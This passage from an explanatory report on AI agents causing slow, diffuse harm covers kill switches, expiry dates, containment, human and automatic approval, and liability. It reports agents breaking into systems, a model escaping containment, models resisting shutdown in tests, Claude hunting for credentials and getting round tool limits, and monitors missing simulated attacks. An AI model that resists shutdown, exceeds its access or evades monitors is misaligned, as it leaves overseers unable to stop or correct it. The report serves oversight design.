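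They also suggest that the rules could focus on high-risk services and on businesses above a certain size. This would miss little diffuse harm, because a large employer's hiring agent or an insurer's pricing agent makes enough decisions for a small bias to show up in the totals, whereas a hobbyist's agent usually does not.

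## Kill switches, expiry dates and revoked credentials

Once monitoring reveals a harmful agent, somebody has to stop it. There is more than one possible kill switch, because an agent needs a running program, credentials, a model, computer chips and electricity, and different people control each of them. Cutting off any one may stop the agent, but it may also stop other things people want to keep running.

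### Seven places to stop an agent

The table lists the main switches from narrowest to broadest. The speeds are rough and don't include the time it takes someone to decide to act.

| Switch | Who can use it | How fast | What else stops | Agents it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Process** (the running program) | Whoever controls the computer | Seconds | Usually nothing | Agents that restart on a schedule or have started other programs |
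| **Session** (one conversation or task) | The user or the agent's provider | Seconds | The rest of that task | Agents that saved their instructions and start a new session |
| **Credentials** | Their owner, or the bank or website that issued them | At once, or when a temporary pass runs out | Anything else that uses them | Agents that hold other credentials |
| **Customer account** | The company that provides the agent or model | Minutes | All of that customer's agents | Agents with an account elsewhere |
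| **Model service** | The developer or a cloud company | Seconds to minutes | Every agent that uses the model there | Agents that can switch to another model |
| **Chips** | Whoever licenses the chips, if such licences come into use | When the current licence runs out | All work on those chips | Agents on unlicensed chips |
| **Electricity** | The data centre, or a utility with legal authority | Minutes for the data centre, far longer for a legal order | Everything in the building | Agents on backup power or in another building |

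A narrow kill switch does little damage if the suspicion that prompted its use turns out to be wrong, so people can use it on weak evidence. That matters for slow harm, because early evidence of it is nearly always weak.

Narrow switches are also easier to get around, even by accident. Ash, the agent in the *Agents of Chaos* experiment, started two background programs with no stopping condition, and closing the conversation would have left both running. In some laboratory tests, models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, so a switch shouldn't depend on the agent's cooperation.

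### How OpenAI stops its own models

OpenAI has published more detail than most companies about how it stops models, largely because its models have caused trouble. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company paused its most advanced models on its research computers wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. Staff then reviewed each piece of paused work to decide what could restart. Much of it was still paused on 18 August, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

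The same document describes a rule for stopping work more selectively. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity and pass anything worrying to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. The company expects them to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively, within another 30 minutes, that the alarm is false.

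This rule requires a pause when there is doubt, whereas a company would normally want proof of harm before stopping a service that customers pay for. The rule is easier to accept in research, where a pause mainly delays the company's own work. The monitoring needs a lot of computing, roughly 20% of what it takes to run the monitored models.

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI made that judgement in hindsight, after it had studied the attack.

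On 20 September, a research model found a gap in a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and it took about two and a half more hours for someone to halt the run by hand. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, the run went about two hours over the limit.

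In November, the company announced OpenAI's *Control Room*, a central system that tracks jobs across its research computers and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains the steps:

1. The monitoring system sends Control Room the ID of the job it wants to stop.
2. The next time that job asks the model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
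3. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses the request.

The halt can take up to 35 seconds because the software keeps a temporary copy of recent permissions, which can be slightly out of date. OpenAI is trying to make the halt immediate. If Control Room breaks down, or somebody disables or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until the service returns, which engineers call failing closed. This guards against a broken switch, but not against the monitoring system failing to send the job's ID.

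Research jobs stop without a human decision if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

The 35-second figure applies only to OpenAI's research. The company has separate arrangements for taking down its public services, so the figure doesn't show how quickly it could stop a customer's agent. Cutting off a model's output also can't recall an email or a payment that the agent has already sent.

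A fast halt is useful only if monitoring detects the problem. Axios also describes a test in which Anthropic's monitoring had ten chances to catch each of 40 simulated attacks. It missed 20 of them all ten times and caught only eight every time. The attacks were designed for the test, so ordinary faults might be easier to spot.

### Revoking credentials

Revoking an agent's credentials limits what it can do but leaves the program running. A bank can cancel the card an agent uses even if the agent runs on an unknown person's private computer. Revocation also disables passwords that would still work after the program is closed.

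Revoking an agent's credentials doesn't always end its access immediately. Many services give an agent a temporary pass, which might last an hour, and a longer-lasting credential that it can exchange for new passes. If the owner cancels only the longer-lasting credential, the agent may keep its access until the current pass runs out. A service can avoid this by checking every request against a list of cancelled passes, though this makes it somewhat slower.

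MuleSoft, a Salesforce subsidiary, sells a product called Agent Kill Switch. Axios reports that an operator can use it to halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account. The product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft claims the halt holds even if the agent tries to evade it.

No such product can block a credential it has no record of. According to TechSpot, OpenAI has confirmed that its agents found developers' keys online and used them to get data from the US Census Bureau. OpenAI could stop the agents, but only the developers or the bureau could cancel the keys, and they would first have to learn that an agent was using them.

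Shared credentials make it harder to shut off a single agent. Suppose a company gives its billing agent and its payroll software the same key. A manager who suspects the agent of overcharging can't revoke the key without also stopping everyone's wages. If each agent has its own key, the manager can revoke the billing agent's key on a much weaker suspicion.

### Chips and electricity

In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that would work only with a valid "operating licence". Axios reports that versions of the technology already exist, but the think tank says engineers would have to strengthen them against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Countries would also have to agree to build the mechanism into all cutting-edge AI chips.

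A chip licence that needed regular renewal would put an expiry date on the hardware. This might help against a dangerous system that needs thousands of advanced chips, but it would do little about an orphaned agent running a small model on an old laptop. Withdrawing a large data centre's licences because of one faulty purchasing agent would also stop the work of every other customer there.

Cutting the power is an even blunter measure, and in the United States the authorities could not do it quickly. That is the conclusion of Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab. They arrange the possible responses to an out-of-control AI system as a ladder of six rungs:

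1. The developer or the company running the system detects the problem.
2. The developer or a cloud company disconnects the system from the network or revokes its credentials.
3. The developer shuts down the model.
4. The data centre's operator shuts down the facility.
5. The authorities force network companies to cut the facility off from the internet.
6. A utility, a grid operator or the government cuts its electricity.

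Cutting electricity is the last step because it is the least precise and costliest response. To show how the earlier steps could fail, Colgan and colleagues imagine a mid-sized firm that licenses a leading model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented computers. The model's developer has no control over the adapted agent. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, creates extra credentials for itself and starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees. It sends the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring doesn't detect any of this.

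The paper identifies five ways in which an order to cut the power could fail. They include:

- **Location**: officials may not know which building the agent is running in. Running a model takes far less computing than training one, so the possible sites are smaller, less visible and more numerous.
- **Backup power**: on-site supplies kept data centres running in two recent events that severed their connection to the grid.
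- **Legal and institutional uncertainty**: neither federal nor state officials could act swiftly within the law.

Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that power grid rules don't provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site because of what its computers are doing. If the companies involved refuse to act, the realistic option is a court order, but the agent might copy itself elsewhere before the court rules.

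Backup power is a serious obstacle because data centres can already operate without the grid. During a heatwave in July 2026, the Department of Energy told data centres on the East Coast to use their backup generators so that homes had more power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). Some planned sites will hardly use the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a count of 12 projects that plan to use on-site power as their main supply, with an announced capacity of about 10.6 gigawatts.

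Disconnecting many data centres at once could also damage the grid, because power stations would suddenly be producing more electricity than customers were using. The Texas grid operator estimates that its system would be at risk if it lost more than about 2,600 megawatts of demand at once, according to the Wall Street Journal's *A New Threat to Power Grids* (2026).

Colgan and colleagues accept that unplugging is unlikely to work against an agent that can set itself up elsewhere faster than officials can find it and issue an order. They also exclude ordinary system failures, because the authorities can order the owners to act. Most of the slow harms considered here are ordinary failures of this kind. A regulator who finds that an AI insurance agent overcharges its users can write to the developer. An orphaned agent may have no owner to write to, but the company renting out the computer it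 runs on could delete its account, so nobody would need to cut power to a data centre.

According to the German broadcaster DW, American politicians have proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would have companies disable or slow down several technical processes to stop a rogue agent. Colgan and colleagues think that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision. The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opposes the Act, arguing that the switch would itself be dangerous. This objection has some force, since attackers would have good reason to target a switch that could stop agents in thousands of hospitals and banks. They would have much less reason to target switches that each stop a single agent.

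### Expiry dates

All the switches described so far, except a chip licence that runs out, need somebody to notice a problem and act. An agent with an expiry date stops unless somebody acts to keep it going.

Zittrain and colleagues discuss a precedent from the internet, where data travel in packets that pass from one router to the next. A mistake in the routers' settings could send a packet round in circles for ever, so each packet carries a number called its "time to live". Every router reduces the number by one, and the router that brings it to zero discards the packet. Zittrain proposes a similar limit for agents, which would stop after a certain number of steps until a human revived them. Some kinds of agent could have more steps than others, and the limit would be visible, so a website might be wary of an agent with a million steps left.

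A step limit works well for busy agents but poorly for those that act rarely. An agent that takes ten steps every morning would reach a limit of 1,000 steps in 100 days, but would take about 274 years to reach a limit of one million. An expiry date would stop it much sooner. But a busy agent could do a lot of damage before any reasonable expiry date, so it makes sense to use both.

The internet's expiry rule works because routers enforce it, whatever the sender wants. Agents have no equivalent enforcement, and some can rewrite their own instructions, so an expiry date in those instructions may not last. It is safer to attach the date to something another party controls, such as a bank card, a login or an account with a model provider.

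The earlier formula for orphaned agents gives a rough idea of how much expiry dates would help. If people abandon 1,000 agents a month and 5% of those still running stop each month, the total settles at 20,000. If every agent must stop three months after its owner last renewed it, only three months' worth of abandoned agents, or about 3,000, can be running at any time. The true figure would probably be lower, because many people will abandon an agent partway through a renewal period. If they do so halfway through on average, about 1,500 will be running.

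### Automatic renewal

These figures assume that a person has to renew each agent. Companies that sell subscriptions have good reason to make renewal automatic, and customers often prefer it. If one abandoned agent in ten renews automatically and the other nine expire, the total is about 4,700 instead of 3,000.

The effect is much worse if the agents that renew automatically are also the ones that last longest. That seems likely, since both depend on a source of money that nobody checks. In the earlier example, where 100 of the 1,000 agents abandoned each month were far more durable than the rest, the total still running came to 11,800. A strict three-month expiry date would reduce that to about 1,900. If the durable agents renewed automatically, the expiry date would only reduce it to about 11,600.

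Asking a human to approve each renewal is better, but people approve many things without reading them. Zittrain gives the example of people granting an app a list of permissions because they want to see its dancing hamster. An agent with access to its owner's email might also click the renewal link itself. The request should therefore require something the agent doesn't have, such as a fingerprint. It could also show what the agent did and spent during the past three months, to give the owner a reason to look.

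Strict renewal would also stop agents that people still want. Suppose the same system includes a million of these, and 2% of their owners miss each renewal. Every three months, the rule would stop 20,000 wanted agents and no more than 3,000 orphaned ones. Many owners would notice and restart their agents, but some would find out only when a bill went unpaid. A grace period would help. For its last two weeks, the agent could lose the power to spend money or change records but still send its owner reminders. Agents that can do little damage could also run longer between renewals than agents with a bank card.

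### Sub-agents, private machines and hidden operators

Many agents can start other agents, and stopping the first may not stop the rest. If each agent expires three months after it starts, it could start a successor shortly before then, and the successor could do the same. The chain could run for years even though no agent in it was more than three months old. To prevent this, a sub-agent should inherit the original agent's expiry date and count its steps against the same limit. Its credentials should also depend on those of the agent that created it, so that revoking the parent's credentials also revokes the sub-agent's.

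That only works within one system. If a travel agent run by one company hires a translation agent run by another, the first company can stop paying the second but can't shut down its agent.

Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that someone has already copied to a private computer. The simplest kill switch is to unplug the computer, but the owner of an orphaned agent has stopped thinking about it. Internet providers could cut off the connection, although Conficker's history suggests that many would not bother. The most practical way to limit these agents is to revoke their credentials for outside services. Without a bank card, email account or logins, an agent on a home computer can still waste electricity and post on sites that require no login, but it can't do much else.

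Some programs have no single host that can shut them down. Zittrain mentions blockchains, networks of computers that jointly keep a record and can run programs. Someone could put enough money into such a program to keep it running for a long time, and then disappear. Switching off an entire blockchain to stop one program would be excessive, and it might be impossible because nobody owns the network.

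When the operator is hidden, as with the MJ Rathbun agent, the victim may have no way to ask for the agent to be stopped. Zittrain suggests that agents carry a kind of licence plate that lets people contact the person or process behind them, though it needn't reveal the person's name to everyone. The operator of an orphaned agent wouldn't answer a complaint, so complaints should also go to the company that hosts the agent. The host could forward the complaint and pause the agent if nobody replied within a week.

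Some people would abuse this. A shop, for example, could file false complaints to stop a rival's sales agent. The host could limit the damage by pausing only the activity named in the complaint, such as sending messages to a particular person, until it had heard from both sides.

### When people depend on the agent

Stopping an agent can do more harm than leaving it alone, because it can replace a diffuse harm with a small risk of an acute one. Suppose the insurance agent that overcharges a million households by £4 a month stops for a month without warning. Together the households save £4 million. But if one household in a thousand fails to notice and lets its policy lapse, 1,000 homes have no insurance, and a serious fire in one of them could ruin a family.

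The developer could avoid this by restoring an earlier version of the agent that didn't overcharge, or by letting the agent compare policies but not buy them. Such options need preparation, because a company can restore an old version only if it has kept one, and its staff can take over an agent's work only if somebody still knows how to do it.

In July, OpenAI paused access to a model it had built for long tasks after the model misbehaved during limited use inside the company. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company designed new tests based on the failures and added monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions. It then restored limited access and gave users more visibility and control.

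Companies may be less willing to pause a product that makes money. *Can we just pull the plug?*, a web page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that it is hard to get companies to turn off their sources of revenue. In its account, companies that saw their models plan to steal the models' own files found reasons to dismiss each incident. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that at least one company will sometimes stop, even at considerable cost. But those pauses affected research and internal use, so they are weak evidence of whether it would pause a slightly biased agent serving millions of paying customers.

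### Which slow harms a switch can end

For most diffuse harms, the speed of the kill switch hardly matters. The overcharging in a million homes costs £48 million a year, or about £53 every 35 seconds. If nobody notices for six months, the households lose £24 million. If the developer then takes a week to stop the agent, the households lose less than £1 million more. Noticing the harm a month sooner would save about four times as much as eliminating that week's delay.

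*Can't we just unplug it?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reaches a similar view about a different danger, which is that AI systems might become powerful very quickly. It suggests that faster server shutdowns may be only "a minor palliative" and warns that people may notice the danger too late. Late detection is an even bigger problem when each victim loses only a few pounds.

A kill switch is still useful once somebody has found the harm, particularly when many agents share a fault and one company can shut them all down. It can also end a harm that is obvious to its victim, such as the harassment in Zittrain's example of a forgotten grudge, if the victim can find someone who can use the switch. Automatic switches could stop agents sooner, but like trading halts on stock exchanges, they need a clearly unusual signal, which a small, steady loss doesn't provide.

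Expiry dates are most useful for orphaned agents, because an expired agent stops even if nobody has noticed any harm or remembers that it exists. They do little about a biased hiring agent, since an employer who is happy with it will renew it every time.

A kill switch is least useful against delayed harm. A maintenance agent that skips a boiler inspection may have stopped running long before the boiler fails. Even if it is still running, switching it off won't repair the boiler or carry out the other inspections it skipped.

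## Containment and clean-up

A kill switch stops an agent from acting further but doesn't undo what it has already done. Containment limits in advance what an agent can reach, spend or change. Operators can set these limits on their own agents, and websites can limit the agents that visit them. Somebody has to repair any harm these limits don't prevent.

### Five limits on an office agent

Suppose a small company gives an agent access to its office inbox and bank account. The agent answers routine questions and pays suppliers, whose genuine bills come to about £4,000 a month. The company could set five kinds of limit:

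| Limit | What it would stop | What it would let through |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow permissions**: the agent can pay only suppliers on an approved list | Payment of a fake invoice from an unknown company | Payment of an inflated invoice from a supplier on the list |
| **Isolation**: it runs on a separate machine that can reach only the mail server and the bank | Reading payroll files, or leaving programs running on office computers | Any harm it can do by email or payment |
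| **Spending cap**: £5,000 a month | Emptying the account | Up to £1,000 a month in overpayments |
| **Rate limit**: 20 emails an hour | Thousands of emails overnight | Six emails to one person in a minute |
| **Human approval**: a manager approves each payment over £500 | A large payment that the manager can see is wrong | Smaller payments, and large ones that the manager approves without reading |

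An isolated environment, or sandbox, protects the company's other files and computers, but the blog AI Weirdness points out that an agent is no longer sandboxed once it can email real people or post on other people's websites. An agent once sent the blog's author six emails within a minute. The rate limit in the table would have allowed all six, so the company should also limit how often its agent can write to any one person.

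Isolation takes work to maintain. As Anthropic explained in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, somebody has to configure each new ability, and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation. An operator who tires of this may remove the limits.

The limits also depend on one another. Anthropic describes an agent that hit a login error and began searching settings files for other credentials. Narrow permissions would be little use if that search succeeded, but a properly isolated machine would have no spare credentials to find. A restriction on one tool can fail similarly if the agent has another way to reach the same resource. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool.

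A spending cap must be higher than a company's genuine bills, so a faulty agent can waste the difference. If 10,000 companies each overpaid by £50 a month, together they would lose £6 million a year without any of them coming near its cap.

The company would need a limit based on comparing prices to catch overpayments that small. For example, the payment software could block a policy renewal until the agent had collected three quotes, and refer any choice more than 2% above the cheapest to a manager. This would counter the preference for the first offer that Microsoft's researchers found in their simulated market, but it would not help if all three sellers had raised their prices together.

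### The case against full autonomy

Human approval has a larger role in the argument of *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), which describes five levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses which available tools to use and when. At the highest, it writes and runs new code. Mitchell and colleagues call an agent fully autonomous if it can write and run new code beyond limits that people set in advance, because it could then override human control.

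They compared the possible benefits and risks at each level of autonomy for 14 values, including privacy, efficiency and safety. More autonomy could make an agent more helpful, but it also increased most of the risks. For example, an agent connected to a bank account so that it can shop could also drain the account. They found no clear benefit from the final step to full autonomy and recommended semi-autonomous agents with clear boundaries and a reliable way for people to overrule them.

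The main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and found the error.

Supporters of fully autonomous AI hope it could correct human errors or help solve problems such as climate change. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control even over a system that could do this. They base their argument on earlier research and companies' product descriptions, so it gives reasons to expect more risk at higher levels of autonomy but doesn't measure how much more.

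It is also unclear which agents they would rule out. Their table puts any system that creates and runs new code at the top level, which would cover ordinary programming agents. Their written definition covers only agents that can go beyond preset limits, so a programming agent in a secure sandbox might be acceptable. Either way, many slow harms require much less autonomy. An agent that can only choose between insurance quotes could still make a million households overpay.

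### How often people approve

The usual objection to human oversight is that people tire of approving requests and stop reading them. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, argues on this basis that having a human in the loop no longer works as intended. The best evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which traditionally asked before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's earlier article reports that users approved 93% of these requests, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Users also start a quarter of interactive sessions in a mode that skips permission checks.

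If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfectly careful user should approve 97% of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. To test how people respond to dangerous requests, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to use the agent in a practice environment and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests, which is consistent with testers getting tired.

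The testers had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful than real users. But they knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to show that approval requests work badly, since it was promoting an automatic replacement. Still, even if real users caught dangerous commands at three times the testers' rate of 13.6%, they would miss most of them.

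People seem to pay more attention when they have a larger decision to make. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections were probably about style or priorities rather than danger, but they suggest that users were at least reading the plans. In the 1980 false alarm, people likewise had one claim to examine and other warning systems to check it against.

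The office manager might therefore do better with one weekly list of payments than with 40 separate requests. If the list showed what each supplier charged last year, a price increase would be easier to spot. People can also save their attention for work that affects others. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a programmer who lets the agent write code unattended but checks each comment it makes on colleagues' work.

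### An automatic approver

Auto mode, Anthropic's replacement for approval requests, became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans in August 2026. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead immediately, as do edits inside the user's project. A second AI model checks most other actions. It first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking, then takes a closer look at anything it flagged. The checker sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve something. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the agent has to ask a human.

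In Anthropic's experiment, the automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It missed 116, and the human testers caught only six of those. The check did somewhat worse in an earlier Anthropic test, where it missed 17% of 52 actions from real work in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The company still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

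These results make a good case for automatic checks against acute harm, such as the deletion of a database. They are less relevant to slow harm because the check looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. A similar check on the office agent would be unlikely to flag a slightly overpriced renewal. A single automatic checker used by 10,000 companies may also miss the same mistake at all of them, whereas tired managers at those companies will miss different ones.

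### Limits set by websites

People who deal with someone else's agent can't choose its permissions, but they can publish rules for it. Since 1994, websites have used a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, the programs that collect pages for search engines, which pages to skip. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar file for agents, called agent-permissions.json. A travel site could use it to let agents check for available seats but require a human to confirm any payment.

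The file would contain two main kinds of rule. Some would apply to particular parts of a page, such as a limit of ten clicks an hour on the "Post" button. The software that controls an agent's browser can check each click against these rules and block clicks that break them. Other rules would be written in ordinary language, such as a ban on sending direct messages to users. The agent would read these as part of its instructions but might not follow them. A malicious site could also hide harmful instructions among its rules, so developers would have to treat the file as untrusted.

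Marro and colleagues expect developers to cooperate because websites would have less reason to block agents that follow the rules. If the most widely used agent software checked the file automatically, developers would have to deliberately choose to ignore it. The researchers acknowledge that sites funded by advertising have less to gain, since even agents that follow the rules don't look at adverts. They have built a tool that writes the file for website owners and another that reads it for agents. But they give no adoption figures, and there seems to be no public count of the websites or agents that use the file.

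An agent can ignore a permission file. Major search engines have generally respected robots.txt, but programs that copy as much data as possible often ignore it. The agents that filled DseWiki with messages were already supposed to read websites without writing to them, so they might have gotten around a permission file too.

Even if agents obey a limit, it can fail if it applies to each agent separately. The agents on DseWiki and the other sites averaged fewer than five posts per name. If each name belonged to a different agent, a limit of ten posts an hour per agent might have stopped very few posts. A limit on total posts from new visitors would have worked much better, though it would also have kept out some people.

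Websites can enforce their rules by blocking agents, but first they have to recognise them. Suppose a site receives 100,000 visits a day, 1,000 of them by agents. A detector that catches 90% of agent visits and wrongly flags 1% of human visits would block 900 visits by agents and 990 by people. Puzzles meant to keep out bots can also obstruct software that helps disabled people use the web. Agent identifiers would make agents easier to recognise, but only if the agents carry them.

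Wikipedia and some open-source software projects have rules against AI-generated contributions. AI Weirdness describes agents that post code and wiki pages anyway. Such rules give volunteers a clear reason to reject the work, but someone has to read it first and suspect that an agent wrote it. The rules also apply only within the project or site that set them. The matplotlib project could refuse an agent's code, but its rules didn't apply to the blog where the agent then attacked the volunteer who had rejected the code.

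### Why the laboratories' limits stop at the laboratory

The strictest recent limits apply to agents that the public never uses. At the end of August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that its cybersecurity tests would run offline by default, and described a detector that blocks attempts to escape from a test environment, ends the task and alerts a human. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its systems. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic also ended live web access for all its internal evaluations after Claude submitted forms on real websites.

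Two weeks later, OpenAI also cut off internet access for the training and evaluation of its most advanced models, according to the company's *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, linked the decision to the company's series of incidents.

Neither company has cut its customers' agents off from the internet. OpenAI says models in development may not yet have completed their safety training, so its *Managing frontier AI risk* lists sandboxes among the safeguards for research. Once customers have the model, OpenAI relies on other protections. Anthropic thinks the behaviour behind its cybersecurity incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, where models run with more safeguards. Customers' agents also need to go online to book a flight or pay a bill.

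The argument about unfinished models is reasonable but incomplete. Claude Haiku 4.5, which sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police, had been available to the public since October 2025. The agent that attacked the matplotlib volunteer also ran on models anyone could use. The only limits on such agents' internet access may be the ones their operators choose.

### Finding and undoing the damage

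When an agent causes harm, halting it can be much quicker than finding out what it did. Anthropic began reviewing records of its cybersecurity tests on 23 July 2026 and stopped all such tests the same day, after finding signs that Claude had reached the internet. The earliest incidents it initially found dated from April, but in August, records its search had missed led it to another from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records, and says it notified everyone affected by the incidents. A small company whose agent caused harm would have fewer records to search, but it might not have kept them.

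Once the operator has a list of the agent's actions, different people have to undo different ones. If the office agent wrongly records that a customer hasn't paid, the company can correct its own accounts. If it overpays a supplier, the supplier has to agree to a refund. If it reports a false debt to a credit agency, the agency must correct the file and tell any lender that has already used it. A website can delete a false accusation, but other sites may have copied it, and their owners may not answer requests to remove it.

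Asking the agent to reverse its own work is risky. In Microsoft's document experiment, models that made edits and then tried to undo them left many files badly damaged. Restoring a backup is safer, but it also removes everything people have correctly added since. If an agent corrupted 50 of 5,000 entries over six months, a company would want to restore only those 50, which requires a history of each entry. Many wikis and some accounting systems keep such histories.

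Some mistakes are easier to undo if there is a delay before they take effect. The office agent's payments could wait in a queue until the next morning, and its emails for ten minutes. This would give people time to cancel an obvious mistake, although nobody would cancel a payment that was only slightly too high.

### Who pays for the repairs

Whoever finds the damage usually has to deal with it at first. DseWiki's moderator deleted thousands of posts without pay, and Scott Shambaugh had to answer the attack on his reputation himself. Repairing a small loss can also take more effort than the loss is worth. A household that has overpaid £48 in a year may not think the money is worth two hours of phone calls.

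Handling all the refunds together would be far cheaper. If the developer of the insurance agent could identify every overcharged household from its records and process each refund for £1, returning the £48 million would cost £1 million. But the developer may never have had the £48 million, because the households paid it to their insurers. The insurers might reply that they only charged the prices they had advertised, and the households would bear the loss until somebody settled the dispute.

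If an agent has been orphaned, there may be nobody to charge for cleaning up after it. The company that hosts an agent could take a deposit before the agent starts and return it when the operator closes the agent down properly. American coal-mining companies have to provide a similar guarantee that they will restore the land. A deposit of £20 would pay for deleting an account and a few hundred unwanted posts, but it would be far too little to repair someone's reputation. Larger deposits would discourage hobbyists, so the amount should depend on what the agent can do.

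### What nobody can reverse

Anthropic rated harmful actions by Claude Code on a scale from 0 to 10. Overwriting a temporary file scored 0, deleting records from a live database 7, and leaking a company's entire source code 10. A company may be able to restore a deleted record from a backup, but it can't take back source code or someone's medical history once strangers have seen it. A leaked password is less serious because its owner can replace it, provided they find out before anyone uses it.

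Many other mistakes can be reversed only for a time. A bank may be able to recover a mistaken payment on the same day, but probably not after the recipient has spent the money and disappeared. A household can renew a lapsed insurance policy before a fire, but not afterwards. Slow harms are especially likely to become irreversible because people notice them late.

Compensation can make up for lost money, but not for an injury from an uninspected boiler or the evenings a volunteer spent deleting messages. It is a poor substitute for a lost career. If a hiring agent undervalued a group of applicants for five years, the employer could apologise and pay them, but other people would have the jobs and five years of experience in them. The employer might not know whom to pay, because its records would show whom the agent rejected but not which of them a fair process would have hired.

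## Liability and insurance

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm. It compensates victims, and lawmakers also rely on it to prevent harm, because a company that expects to pay for its agent's mistakes has a reason to avoid them. In principle, this is true even when the harm falls on outsiders. But somebody has to notice the harm, prove who caused it and find a defendant who can pay, and each step is difficult when the harm is diffuse.

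### A $20 million harm that costs the company $40,000

Suppose a company's agent makes billing mistakes that cost a million people $20 each in bank charges. The company gains nothing from the mistakes and could have prevented them all by spending $1 million on better checks. The checks would be well worth it for society, since they would save $20 million.

Claiming $20 back takes an hour of forms and phone calls, so only one victim in 500 files a claim. The company pays 2,000 people $20 each, or $40,000. Skipping the checks still saves the company a net $960,000.

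More generally, a precaution that costs *C* and prevents harm *H* is worth the company's money only if

*C* < *q* × *H*

where *q* is the share of the harm that the company expects to pay for. Here *q* is 0.2%, and the checks would become worthwhile only above 5%. Handling the claims costs money too, but at $100 each that adds just $200,000. Bad publicity could add more, if a journalist took an interest in 2,000 complaints about $20.

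The table compares some other rules, using invented probabilities:

| Rule | What the company expects to pay | Worth spending $1 million on checks? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary damages, one victim in 500 claims | $40,000 | No |
| Triple damages, same claimants | $120,000 | No |
| Damages multiplied by 500, same claimants | $20 million | Yes |
| Group action for the full loss, with a 10% chance that somebody brings it and wins | $2 million | Yes |
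| The same action, but only 5% of victims collect and the company keeps the rest | $100,000 | No |
| Regulator's fine of $20 million, with a 2% chance | $400,000 | No |
| Regulator's fine of $60 million, with a 2% chance | $1.2 million | Yes |

Multiplying damages by 1/*q*, here 500, would make the company pay for the whole harm. But each claimant would then get $10,000 for a $20 loss, so many more people would claim, some of them falsely. If one person in 100 claimed, the company would pay $100 million, five times the harm. American courts might also object. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said few punitive awards of ten or more times the actual loss would be constitutional, though it left room for larger multiples where especially bad conduct caused only a small loss.

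A group action combines everyone's claims in one case. No lawyer would take on a single $20 claim, but a million of them total $20 million, and a lawyer paid a quarter of that would receive $5 million. The effect on the company depends on what happens to money that victims don't collect. A court could have the company credit every affected account automatically, or give the uncollected money to a charity.

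Companies can often prevent group actions through their contracts. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple objected to paying $30.22 in sales tax on phones advertised as free. The Supreme Court upheld a contract term that required customers to bring disputes individually and in arbitration, a private alternative to court. Such terms generally bind only people who accepted the contract, so they restrict an agent's users more than other people it harms.

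A regulator can act without waiting for victims to come forward, and can set fines high enough to make up for the cases it misses. If it catches one case in 50, the fine has to exceed $50 million before it makes financial sense for a company to spend $1 million on checks. A fine that large could bankrupt a small firm, and it would not by itself compensate anyone.

### Proof, hidden operators and empty accounts

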